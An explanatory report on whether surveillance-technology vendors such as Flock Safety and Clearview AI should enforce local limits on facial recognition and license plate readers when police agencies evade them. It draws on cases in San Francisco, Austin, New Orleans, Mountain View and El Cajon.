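# Should AI vendors enforce local legal restrictions that their government customers evade?

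## What is in dispute between lawmakers, agencies and vendors

Police departments and other public agencies buy much of their surveillance technology from private vendors, and many vendors keep running the software and storing the data after the sale. Cities and states limit what their agencies may do with facial recognition, license plate readers and similar systems. Some agencies break or evade these limits. Lawmakers, police, civil liberties groups and vendors disagree over whether vendors should then enforce them.

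Suppose a city council bans live facial recognition, which scans the faces of people walking past a camera, but lets the police keep searching old photographs. The police department already has software that can do both, and it uses the live system without the council's knowledge. A few months later, a support engineer at the vendor logs in to fix a fault and finds a list of wanted people loaded into the live system and alerts going to officers' phones every day.

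The council here is the governing body, the elected body whose rules bind the agency; elsewhere it might be a state legislature. The police department is the agency, or client. The supplier is the vendor, a company (sometimes a nonprofit) that provides the system or the service it runs on. Evasion includes both open breaches, like this one by the police, and any route to a forbidden result that the rule does not clearly cover. The council wrote its ban for the police, and the vendor's formal tie to the city is a contract, but the vendor is currently the only party outside the police department that knows about the breach.

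### What a surveillance ordinance contains

A surveillance ordinance is a local law that bans a surveillance technology or requires agencies to get approval for it, accept limits on its use and publish reports. The ACLU of Wisconsin counts 26 American jurisdictions that have adopted laws based on one model, Community Control Over Police Surveillance. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, these laws usually require the agency to write an impact report and a use policy for each new technology, and the elected body to vote on the purchase. In many places, the agency must then report every year on what it did. Several jurisdictions also include some means of enforcement.

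San Francisco was the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, as Mehrotra reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019). The review that led to the ban stemmed from a case in which a license plate reader misidentified Denise Green's Lexus as stolen. Six officers forced Green to her knees at gunpoint, and the city later spent $500,000 settling the lawsuits.

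The San Francisco Administrative Code requires city departments to get a written use policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, before they seek money for surveillance technology, buy or borrow it, or use it for a purpose or in a place that no approved policy covers. They also need an approved policy before they agree to share the technology with an outside body or to receive that body's data regularly. The board is to approve a policy only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy will protect civil liberties, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's audit of the law, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). Departments reported on each technology every year until a December 2024 amendment changed this to one combined report every two years.

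The code is stricter about facial recognition. Departments may not obtain, keep or use it, or use information derived from it, on city-issued software or devices. The code makes exceptions for results that a department receives without asking and then logs, and for products with a manufacturer-installed function that the department cannot delete, so long as nobody uses it. A city can therefore lawfully own a product that has facial recognition switched off, and its compliance may depend on a setting that the vendor can see.

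The San Francisco ban also has gaps. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying that compliance would obstruct their investigations, and the auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at one office and 22 at the other. In March 2024 voters allowed the police to try a new technology for a year before proposing a policy for it, and to keep using it afterwards unless the board says no. The same measure exempted police drones in vehicle pursuits, and the auditors read that exemption as covering facial recognition run on the drones' video. A vendor trying to enforce the ban would first need to know which department was using its product and for what.

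### How plate readers and face searches work

A license plate reader is a camera system that records the plates of passing vehicles in a searchable database. The cameras sit on poles, bridges or patrol cars, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025). Software reads the plate in each image and stores it with the vehicle's type and color, the location, the date and the time. It can immediately check the plate against a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alert an officer to a match. Police can also search the stored records to see where a car has been, and most of the recent scrutiny concerns this use. By the end of August 2026, volunteers had mapped over 137,000 such cameras in the United States and attributed more than 80% of them to one vendor, Flock Safety of Atlanta, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and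 Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026).

Data sharing makes the network hard to govern locally. Each of Flock's clients owns the data from its own cameras, and its administrator decides whether to open that data to one other department, every agency within a set distance, or every agency in the state. A client can also join National Lookup, whose members can search for a complete plate number across all the other members' cameras. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by its chief executive, Garrett Langley, describes these options. Lookup features are settings that open one agency's plate data to searches across a state or the country. The ACLU cites a company figure that three quarters of Flock's police clients had enrolled in National Lookup. Some may have enrolled unintentionally. A specialist interviewed by the trade association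 ASIS International said that some platforms share widely by default, and recalled a police chief who had not known that his department had opted in.

Officers must give a reason for every search on Flock's system. The system then records who searched what, when and why in an audit log for each agency whose cameras the search reached.

The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes the two main forms of face search. In a retrospective search, police start with a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and software compares it with custody photographs. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and a trained operator decides whether any is a match. In live recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost compares each passer-by with a watchlist that police have drawn up for the occasion. If two faces are similar enough,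 the system sends both images to officers nearby, who decide whether to approach the person.

The police set the threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. With a lower threshold, the system finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. At the settings that two British forces used, testers in 2023 found that the live system picked out 89% of the people on a watchlist. It wrongly flagged at most one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 images. Both forms of facial recognition compare faces in the same way, so a single product can do both, and police can keep that product even if their council bans one form and allows the other.

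### Who enforces the rules now, and why they find out late

The governing body can act through the budget and the contract. The Berkeley Municipal Code (2018), for instance, gives the City Council alone a right to cancel or suspend a surveillance contract. A vendor that wanted to cut off service in Berkeley would need authority from a source other than the ordinance.

In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the city of El Cajon, alleging that its police had broken state law by sharing license plate data with agencies in more than two dozen states (CalMatters, 2025). The case was still going a year later, according to *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026). The dispute is partly over the law's wording. It allows sharing with a "public agency", which the city attorney of Escondido once interpreted to include police in other states. Bonta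 and the law's sponsor disagree with that interpretation, inewsource (2025) reported, and Escondido has since changed its practice.

Residents can also sue. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) amendment, a person affected by a violation must first give written notice and allow 30 days for a correction. After that, the person can ask a court to order one, and the city pays the legal fees if it loses. The suit is against the city, and the clause does not mention the vendor. Berkeley allows itself 90 days and caps the fees at $15,000. Such suits have changed practice. The sheriff of Marin County, for example, settled with the ACLU and agreed to share plate data only within California. But a California appeals court has since interpreted the state's plate reader law to require "actual harm". In King (2026), *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme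 Court to Recognize the Harm*, the ACLU argues that mass collection is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent. If the requirement stands, residents who cannot show a further injury will find it harder to sue.

Britain relies more on permanent oversight bodies. An information commissioner and an equality commission regulate police use of facial recognition, and others inspect forces, investigate complaints and check compliance.

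All of these enforcers need someone to tell them about the breach. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors wrote in 2019 that reporting should let the board and the public verify that departments were following the safeguards. Six years later, the auditors found that no office was responsible for checking compliance. Departments report their own emergency uses, up to 60 days after the event, and the complaints against them. In some cases, the auditors wrote, the city "may never become aware" of a violation. One full-time employee administered the ordinance. San Jose had four full-time employees and a part-timer for similar work, and it reviewed the police department's access logs itself.

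Elsewhere, breaches have come out through the press and records requests. New Orleans police secretly used live face recognition for two years despite a city law, as Stanley recounts in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026). A vendor that keeps the audit log can detect breaches much sooner. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better ...* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the police department of Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit function showed that they had misused license plate data. That department chose to look for misuse and acted on what it found, but cases are harder when a department's own leaders want the forbidden use.

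### What a vendor can do

Vendor enforcement means any step a vendor takes to stop or expose a client's breach. Roughly from mildest to strongest, a vendor can:

1. Warn the client. Since January 2024 Flock has made officers outside Illinois attest that they will comply with Illinois's limits before they reach camera data from that state.
2. Change settings. Flock says that it has disabled National Lookup in California, where the law forbids sharing across state lines. In June 2025 it also began to exclude searches of Illinois cameras when the stated reason points to a purpose that Illinois prohibits.
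3. Refuse a request, for example to load a watchlist or to turn on a function that the city has banned.
4. Tell the governing body or a regulator.
5. Suspend the service, for one user or for the whole agency. Flock's new audit tool is to lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until the agency has reviewed them.
6. Terminate the contract.

Vendors can warn a client, change its settings or refuse its requests without involving anyone else. Reporting the client to the council involves the body above it, and the vendor may lose the contract as a result. Suspending service can stop officers from using the tool lawfully on other cases the same day. These responses are only roughly in order of severity, since a changed setting that blocks every search would disrupt an agency more than a private letter to a regulator.

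### Whose rule the vendor enforces

In the invented case, the council made the rule, so a vendor that turns off live recognition holds the police to a decision by elected representatives. If the council had instead allowed live recognition, the vendor might still have turned it off because its own acceptable use policy, the list of forbidden uses in its contract, ruled it out. The police would lose the same function, but a private company would have overridden a choice that the city was entitled to make. The AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, over limits that the company itself had set, is of this second kind. People often conflate the two, but an objection to a vendor writing rules for the police may have little force against a vendor applying rules that a legislature wrote.

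Flock has both enforced limits set by local lawmakers and imposed its own rules on police clients. In his 2025 statement, Langley wrote that cooperation with federal immigration enforcement was "a local decision" and not the company's. The Illinois filter fits that position because Illinois legislators had chosen the forbidden purposes. In August 2026, the company announced requirements for all its police clients, whatever their local law. By January 1, 2027, each must use the audit tool, and officers must enter a case code before a search. Flock also cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven. Another change falls somewhere between the two approaches, since Flock will provide a control that lets the city or its police choose which types of offense outside agencies may search their data for.

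Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, told Rankin and Lauer that department policy was more likely than company changes to produce the right balance. His view concerns who should write the rules and leaves open who should act when a department ignores an existing one.

Sometimes the vendor itself causes the breach. Mountain View, California, had a policy stricter than state law, under which even other California police agencies needed its police department's approval before searching its license plate data. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock turned on a nationwide search setting for the city's first camera without the police department's permission or knowledge, and several federal agencies accessed the camera's data between August and November 2024. A statewide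 setting also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the department had not approved. That setting stayed on for 17 months before the police noticed, as Mountain View Voice reported in *Amid immigration crackdown Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

The city credits its own audit with the discovery, but Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) reports that it came after the newspaper requested records. The city had reason to blame its supplier, and 17 months is a long time for a department not to check a setting. But Flock's record-keeping counts heavily against it. Langley promises in his statement that the audit trail preserves every search permanently, yet the city reports that Flock kept no records for the months of nationwide access, so the city cannot tell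 whether anyone obtained plate data. The police chief switched the cameras off, and councilmembers strongly supported ending the contract, San José Spotlight reported.

Hardly anyone would dispute that a vendor in Flock's position in Mountain View has to stop breaking its client's rules. The dispute is over whether a vendor should act when it discovers, like the engineer in the invented case, that its client is evading a rule lawmakers adopted, and if so, how far it should go without being asked.

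## How public agencies get round restrictions on their technology

A vendor can act only on evasion it can detect, and whether it can detect evasion depends on how the agency gets round the rule. Sometimes the vendor knows because it does part of the forbidden work itself. In other cases, an employee could find the breach by checking the company's own records. But some forbidden searches look exactly like lawful ones to the vendor. In the documented cases, police have asked a neighboring department to run a search, taken results from a group they never hired, searched on behalf of an agency that the law bars from access, or hidden the purpose of a search.

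### Asking a neighboring department to run the search

San Francisco's ban covers information derived from facial recognition as well as the software, so its police may not ask another department to search for them. MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, found that they had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban took effect in 2019, none of which produced a match. Two officers had asked a fusion center, a hub where state and local police pool information, to identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. One of them also asked the police in nearby Daly City. The department disclosed the requests in its annual surveillance report, and a spokesman conceded that they violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department.

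Those five are only the requests that the department acknowledged. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police also commonly sent other agencies "be on the lookout" flyers with a suspect's picture, and that those agencies might run a face search without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory." In 2020 a regional fusion center did send San Francisco police a face match for a man they charged with illegally firing a gun. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means. The center's director said his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a hit. The city's code excuses a department that receives results without asking and logs them, so a flyer could get officers the same information without clearly breaching the code.

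Austin's council tried to close this gap in advance. Its 2020 resolution bars city employees from using facial recognition, or information obtained from it, unless there is an imminent threat and the city manager approves. Austin officers still received the results of at least 13 face searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers asked for a search by email at least six times. In at least seven other cases, it is unclear whether anyone asked. Two men picked out by the searches were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared. Austin's police department said that neither it nor the city had authorized these uses.

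Leander's police ran the searches on Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of images that the company has collected from social media and other websites. Each search came from a paying client in a city with no ban, and one Leander officer ran most of them. Nothing in MacMillan's account suggests that Clearview could tell which suspects were wanted in Austin. Clearview forbids clients to share their access with anyone outside the agency, but an officer who runs the search himself and emails the result has arguably kept to that rule.

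Clearview knew that clients were sharing results. In 2023 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told them that the company would restrict the software's export function because so much sharing was hurting the business and could lead to mistakes. The Leander officer later appears to have copied and pasted images into emails, which a limit on exports could not prevent, so Clearview probably could not have identified the Austin searches. It could have required officers to state for whom they were searching, though an officer helping a colleague get around a ban might not have answered truthfully. Even if the answer were truthful, Austin's resolution does not bind Leander, which was Clearview's client.

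When Pittsburgh passed its facial recognition ban in 2020, councilman Ricky Burgess warned that the city's police were already using the technology through the state of Pennsylvania, and called the bill "window dressing."

### Taking results from a group the city never hired

The New Orleans City Council banned facial recognition in 2020, then voted 5–2 in July 2022 to let police use it for certain crimes. Two weeks later it added safeguards. The draft required a judge to approve each request, but the council dropped this requirement after the criminal court judges said they did not understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The final version required the police to report their requests to the council every quarter.

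The ordinance also required police to search by sending a still image to a state fusion center in Baton Rouge, where examiners returned a match only if at least two of them agreed. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) explains that police could search only for specific suspects in violent crimes and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool" in public places. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often found nobody. A 2023 audit counted 19 requests and one confirmed match, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

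Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, offered a much faster alternative. It has access to about 5,000 cameras around the city, many of them on private businesses. In early 2023 Lagarde began adding face-recognition cameras, buying some with an $87,000 bequest, and their number grew to more than 200. He built the database of faces partly from police mug shots. When a camera matched a passer-by to someone on a list of wanted suspects, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

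Individual officers downloaded the app and signed up for alerts, Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. The city paid nothing for this and had no formal contract with Project NOLA, so the council had no purchase to vote on and no contract to inspect.

Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its face recognition cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests. The Washington Post could not verify the number, because the city kept no count and the nonprofit does not publish all its cases. Without a full list, nobody can say how often the system picked out the wrong person. The newspaper found dozens of arrests in which the cameras had played a role, including those of at least four people who faced only nonviolent charges. The police left all of these cases out of their mandatory reports to the council. In most of the arrests for which the newspaper got detailed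 records, the officers' reports did not mention a face match either.

Some city officials argued that none of this broke the ordinance, since the police neither owned the cameras nor employed Lagarde. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbor who sees a crime from her window. Three years earlier, according to Governing, a councilman had similarly argued that the original ban still let investigators use information "if it was dropped into their lap."

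The comparison with a neighbor at the window might hold for an unprompted call. It is much less convincing when the police are looking for a particular man and ask for help. In a stolen-phone case that the Post reconstructed from the police report and one of Project NOLA's Facebook posts, a detective sent Lagarde still images from city cameras and asked for help finding the thief. Project NOLA searched its video for the man's clothing, found a clearer view of his face and used facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective compared that name with photographs on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watchlist. A few days later, the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and sent an alert to the police, who arrested him. A police sergeant disputed part of this account, saying that the detective had wanted only video of the suspect and that Lagarde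 sometimes overstated the technology's role.

Project NOLA knew what it was doing for the police, because it received their requests, controlled the watchlist and sent the alerts. The ordinance was public, though Lagarde may have shared the district attorney's view that it did not apply. Either way, Project NOLA was unlikely to enforce the ordinance, because live alerts were its own project and strict compliance would have meant shutting them off for city police.

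The companies that made its equipment had much less access to the facts. Several of the cameras looked nearly identical to models from Dahua, a Chinese manufacturer that also made the app. Lagarde would not name his supplier. A manufacturer whose cameras feed a nonprofit's control room probably could not have known that the local police were using them in violation of a city ordinance.

In February 2025 the Post began requesting records about the alerts. In early April, after a captain identified them as a potential problem, the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the program. In an email on April 8, she told Lagarde to keep the alerts off until she was sure they complied with the law and department policy. The alerts then went to Project NOLA's staff, who passed suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and email.

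NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reports that Lagarde was still sending the city's police what he called "unsolicited" tips that December. Officers were also still sending him photographs of people they wanted to find, according to emails from November 2025 that Stanley cites. When a researcher complained, the department replied that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. The council had meanwhile considered legalizing the arrangement but had not done so. Lagarde said he checked each request by asking for a case number. A case number confirms that an investigation exists, but the ordinance also limits which crimes qualify and who may run the search. Lagarde had known since April 8 that the police chief had doubts about the alerts' legality.

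### Searching for an agency that the law keeps out

California law, as the state's attorney general interprets it, bars police from sharing license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Washington State prohibits its police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. A federal agent can get round both laws by asking a local officer to run a search.

Reporters first documented this on a large scale in May 2025. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* drew on a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, a Flock client. The log listed more than 4,000 searches that local and state police around the country had run at the federal government's request, as an informal favor, or with a possible immigration focus. The searches ran from June 2024 to May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance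 Cameras Nationwide*. Officers had typed reasons such as "illegal immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement), and Illinois law forbids using plate reader data for immigration enforcement.

Similar entries soon turned up in other logs. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) examined one month of Riverside County's log and identified more than 100 searches that Southern California agencies had run for federal immigration authorities. Santa Cruz Local's *Dozens of California agencies shared license plate data with feds* (2025) counted nearly 4,000 searches of Santa Cruz's cameras by 32 agencies over about 16 months. The reasons given included immigration-related terms. RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025) reported that more than 700 searches in Spokane County, Washington, in the first half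 of 2025 had only "ICE" listed as the reason.

Adding these figures together would overstate the evasion, because a single search can appear in the logs of thousands of agencies and many of the officers worked where helping ICE is legal. In January 2026, for example, Florida's wildlife police ran 38 immigration searches, each across more than 5,000 camera networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The governor had enrolled them in a federal program that gives local officers immigration powers, so they were not evading any rule of their own. Any breach would be by a camera owner that left its data open to them in a state that forbids such sharing. Flock told 404 Media that it blocks these searches where they are illegal.

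The most detailed study comes from Washington State. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, drew on records from more than 30 agencies and found that federal immigration agents had reached license plate data in several ways. At least eight agencies shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it. The researchers could not tell whether those ten had given it access by joining National Lookup.

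The researchers found far fewer cases of Washington police running searches as a favor to federal agencies. The clearest was on May 23, 2025, when someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. They believe this almost certainly broke state law. Other entries are harder to judge. Police in Kent wrote "HSI assist," referring to Homeland Security Investigations, which has historically pursued crimes such as drug trafficking and child exploitation. But the federal government had reportedly moved about 90% of HSI's investigators to deportation work by then, so the note could refer to a lawful drug case or a forbidden immigration search.

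Flock must have known the Border Patrol was using its system, because the agency had its own accounts under a pilot program that Flock had not disclosed. After journalists discovered the access in August 2025, Flock acknowledged it had "communicated poorly" and had inadvertently given inaccurate information. It said it would label federal users separately and keep them out of statewide and nationwide searches.

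Flock could have known the first time a local officer entered "ICE" as the reason for a search, because its system recorded the reason and the agency searching, and the company knew which states the cameras were in. Yet it introduced its filter for Illinois cameras only in June 2025, weeks after journalists had found the searches in one town's copy of the log. The agencies could also have checked, but when the University of Washington researchers asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its audit reports, the city replied that it had never run any.

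A vendor that acted on these entries alone would sometimes accuse the wrong people. The Riverside County Sheriff's Office logged four searches as "hsinvest," which looks like a reference to Homeland Security Investigations, but told The Markup that they concerned narcotics and involved no federal agency. A North Carolina police chief gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, a similar explanation for a search labeled "Employment Background." The chief blamed the wording and said that a background check had revealed a possible breach of a protective order. Outsiders cannot easily verify either explanation, but a vendor could at least ask for the case file before suspending anyone.

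### Hiding the purpose of a search

Guidance from California's attorney general requires police to state a purpose every time they use plate reader data. The Markup found that more than 64,000 of the 491,000 searches in the Riverside log, or about 13%, gave only a vague reason such as "investigation" or "criminal justice." The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that lawyers suing Norfolk, Virginia, found the entries "cj," "stolen" and "inv" in nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer there repeatedly wrote "la la la la," and nobody noticed. ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as It Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* describes an Oregon department that entered "hehehe" 20 times in one month, and Flock's system accepted it each time.

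Most officers who write vague entries are probably just in a hurry. An officer looking for a stolen car has little reason to write more than "inv" if the software accepts it. A vendor reading the log could therefore have seen that the officer had not given a proper reason, but could not have known whether the search was forbidden.

Officers also have good reason to write less about their searches than they used to, because candid entries have embarrassed departments even where no law forbade the search. EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether students lived in the district, over half of their searches in a 15-month period. According to 404 Media, authorities have warned police to be "as vague as permissible" about why they use Flock.

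Flock has also reduced what outsiders can see. In December 2025 it told clients that the audits listing other agencies' searches would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched or the reasons they typed, according to *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), an article on a site that campaigns against the company. Flock said the change was meant to protect investigations and officers. Journalists and researchers had used these audits to find many of the searches made for ICE. Officers still have to enter a reason, so Flock still receives information that other agencies and the public no longer get.

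An outright lie about the reason for a search is even harder to detect. If an officer searches for an immigrant's car and types "stolen vehicle," the entry looks the same as a true one. To detect the lie, the vendor would have to compare the entry with the department's case file, and a department that tolerated the search would have little reason to hand the file over. Nobody knows how many searches are logged under false reasons. The published counts include only searches where officers typed "ICE."

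### Officers who misuse the system for themselves

Officers also break the rules by using plate readers to follow partners, former partners and acquaintances. These officers are deceiving their own departments, so this is not a way for an agency to get round restrictions. The Institute for Justice had listed 197 incidents of plate reader abuse by September 2026. Many are of this kind, though the list also includes mistaken stops and unauthorized access by outside agencies. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches for a former girlfriend and her acquaintances.

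Private misuse should be easier for a vendor to detect, because an obsessed officer tends to look up the same few plates repeatedly. In Milwaukee, investigators found that an officer had searched for his partner's plate 124 times, entering "investigation" each time, Kilmer reported in Urban Milwaukee. Yet the case was discovered only because an alleged victim looked up their own plate on a website that publishes Flock's audit logs. Once a department learns of such a case, it usually has good reason to act.

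An officer searching on ICE's behalf may look up a plate only once, for a real investigation and with a supervisor's approval. Software that looks for abnormal patterns could easily miss that search. If the vendor did flag it, the alert might go to the supervisor who approved it. Savannah caught six employees with Flock's audit function, but that is weak evidence that the same tool would catch a department evading its own city's law.

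### AI tools that write police reports

The documented evasions mostly involve face searches and plate readers rather than chatbots or report-writing software. In one Texas case, police did use report-writing software, but without any apparent breach of a rule on its use. The Johnson County Sheriff's Office searched more than 80,000 Flock cameras, including some in Washington State, where abortion is legal, for a woman who had taken abortion pills. The logged reason was "had an abortion, search for female." According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, a sergeant then wrote part of the police report with Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon that drafts reports from body camera audio, and disclosed this in the report.

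The officer who ran the search wrote that he had feared for the woman's safety. The report drafted with Draft One also described deputies discussing the legal implications, including whether they could charge her. Flock received a few typed words about the search, while Axon's software processed a recording of officers talking about the case. Software like this could give a vendor much better evidence of why police ran a search, if its contract lets employees review the material.

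## Working out which law binds the agency

A vendor with good evidence of what an officer did still has to show that a rule forbade it. It has to find the rule in force, check whom the rule binds, read the exceptions and make sure no higher law overrides it. If the rule can be read two ways, the vendor also needs to know who has authority to choose between them. Flock would have to do this for more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*, a court filing from early 2026.

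The rule that binds an agency may be outside the city's ordinances. Austin's facial recognition ban is a council resolution, Mountain View kept its strictest limits on license plate data in a policy, and California's plate reader law is in the state's Civil Code.

### Whether a ban covers another department's results

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition also covers matches from other departments. Pittsburgh's ban exempts databases and technology "regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity." The ban in Northampton, Massachusetts, has no such exemption, but the city's police chief, Jody Kasper, said officers could use results from other agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow, a policy counsel at the ACLU, disagreed, because the ban forbids the city from spending any resources, including staff time, on facial recognition.

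In 2021, reporters compared 17 bans for The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. In six of the cities, officials said that police could still get information from facial recognition. The bans in Boston, Madison and Alameda had wording like Pittsburgh's. Police in Madison said they could use tips from businesses, while police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept results only from other law enforcement agencies. Councils may have amended these bans since 2021, but even with a current list of cities with bans, a vendor would not know which requests to refuse.

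Neither Kasper nor Marlow has the authority to settle what Northampton's ban means. A vendor that followed either would be taking a side, and it would probably hear the police chief's view first because the police are its client.

### Whom the rule binds

A city's rules usually bind only its own agencies. Mike Sena, who directs the fusion center that sent San Francisco police a face match in 2020, told The Markup that the city's ban does not apply to his center. The center runs a face search whenever it gets a request to identify someone. A company that supplies the center therefore has a client that isn't breaking any rule, even when the center sends results to officers who are barred from using them.

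In New Orleans, the same cameras served agencies under different rules. The 2022 ordinance regulates the city's use of facial recognition. After the police chief paused alerts to her officers in April 2025, Project NOLA kept sending them to the state police and to federal agencies such as the Marshals Service, according to its founder, Bryan Lagarde (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). To follow the ordinance, an operator like Project NOLA would have to sort alerts by recipient. Switching off the cameras would also stop uses that the ordinance does not cover.

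Portland, Oregon, went further than most cities by also banning facial recognition by businesses in places open to the public. A Portland shop that ran face searches and sent the results to police could itself be breaking the law. Portland made an exception for organizations that need the technology to comply with federal, state or local law, such as the border agency at the airport.

### El Cajon and the meaning of "public agency"

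California's 2015 plate reader law, Senate Bill 34, bars public agencies from sharing plate data "except to another public agency." It defines a public agency as "the state, any city, county, or city and county," and their agencies, including police. El Cajon, a city near San Diego, interprets this to include police departments in other states but not federal agencies, according to KPBS's *El Cajon police and attorney general clash over sharing license plate data* (2025). The words "any city" partly support that reading, because the definition does not add "in California."

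El Cajon's police chief, Jeremiah Larson, defended sharing the city's camera data with agencies outside California. He told KPBS that criminals ignore boundaries and that sharing had helped police catch people who were robbing stores in several states. The city's cameras recorded more than 682,000 vehicles in one 30-day period, and over 100 agencies outside the state could search those records. The city bars immigration searches of its data, but the California Attorney General argues that the state has no control over what those agencies do with it, including passing it to federal agents.

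The state's lawyers argue that in a California statute, "the state" means California, and the cities and counties listed after it are California's too. Another part of the same law requires any public agency that plans to run plate readers to hear public comment first. California cannot order a police department in Texas to hold a public meeting, so the lawyers argue that "public agency" must mean a Californian one. They also note that the bill originally defined the term as "every state agency and every local agency," and that legislators changed this to "the state" in July 2015.

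The public comment argument is probably the state's strongest, because it comes from the text of the law and is hard to reconcile with the city's interpretation. The state's argument based on a 2025 bill is much weaker. Legislators passed the bill, which would have confirmed the attorney general's interpretation, but the governor vetoed it for budgetary reasons. A vetoed bill is weak evidence of what a different legislature meant ten years earlier. El Cajon could even argue that legislators would not have needed to clarify a law that was already clear.

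The state warned El Cajon several times before suing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, explained the state's interpretation of the law in a bulletin to all California police agencies in October 2023 and wrote to El Cajon the following August. His office spoke to the city attorney in June 2025, then asked in writing for confirmation that the sharing would stop. El Cajon did not reply, and Bonta sued on October 3. San Diego's police had received an almost identical letter, KPBS reported, and stopped sharing outside the state. In an internal order, *Sharing of Automated License Plate Recognition Data per SB34* (2025), the San Diego Police Department told officers that state law forbids such sharing.

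An attorney general's bulletin carries weight but does not bind a court, so Bonta has asked a judge to declare what the law means. He told inewsource he hopes this will "put this issue to bed." The court scheduled a hearing for February 19, 2026, but Coffey reported that the case was still in court in late October, so the dispute over the wording remains open. Even appeal courts can leave a vendor without a clear answer. Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* explains that two California panels split in 2026 over who may sue under the same law.

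In a notice to California agencies, Flock Safety said that in June 2025 it had stopped out-of-state agencies from setting up new links to California data. It also removed existing links, but only "with customer consent." El Cajon apparently did not consent, since the state found over 100 outside agencies on the city's list in January 2026. Flock applied the state's interpretation to new links and let its client decide about the old ones. This is hard to defend as a reading of the law, because an old link would break it just as much as a new one. It makes more sense as a cautious response to a dispute that no court had settled, since cutting the old links over El Cajon's objection would have meant taking the state's side against a client.

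### New Orleans tries to change its rule

The rule can also change while a vendor is deciding. After the New Orleans police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the live alerts, she asked the council to loosen its ordinance. Council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas drafted a replacement that would have let police use live face recognition to find missing people and to investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The police could have hired Project NOLA or, as Kirkpatrick preferred, built their own system. Either way, the council would have received quarterly reports on the number of scans, the watchlists, the matches and the arrests, Biometric Update reported.

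Supporters pointed to the attack on Bourbon Street that killed 14 people on New Year's Day 2025 and to a mass jailbreak that May. Police had used facial recognition to identify one of the ten escaped inmates. The ACLU instead wanted the council to restore a moratorium, and it also wanted an independent audit.

The council postponed the matter several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, eventually withdrew the ordinance. A campaign spokesperson told Axios that it needed "further study on impacts" and mentioned legal questions about a new state immigration law (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*).

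In August 2026 the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). A month later New Orleans turned down a $300 million federal grant program for high-tech policing, as Ludwig reported in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026). Neither decision authorized live face recognition, and in 2026 Stanley still described the practice as contrary to city law.

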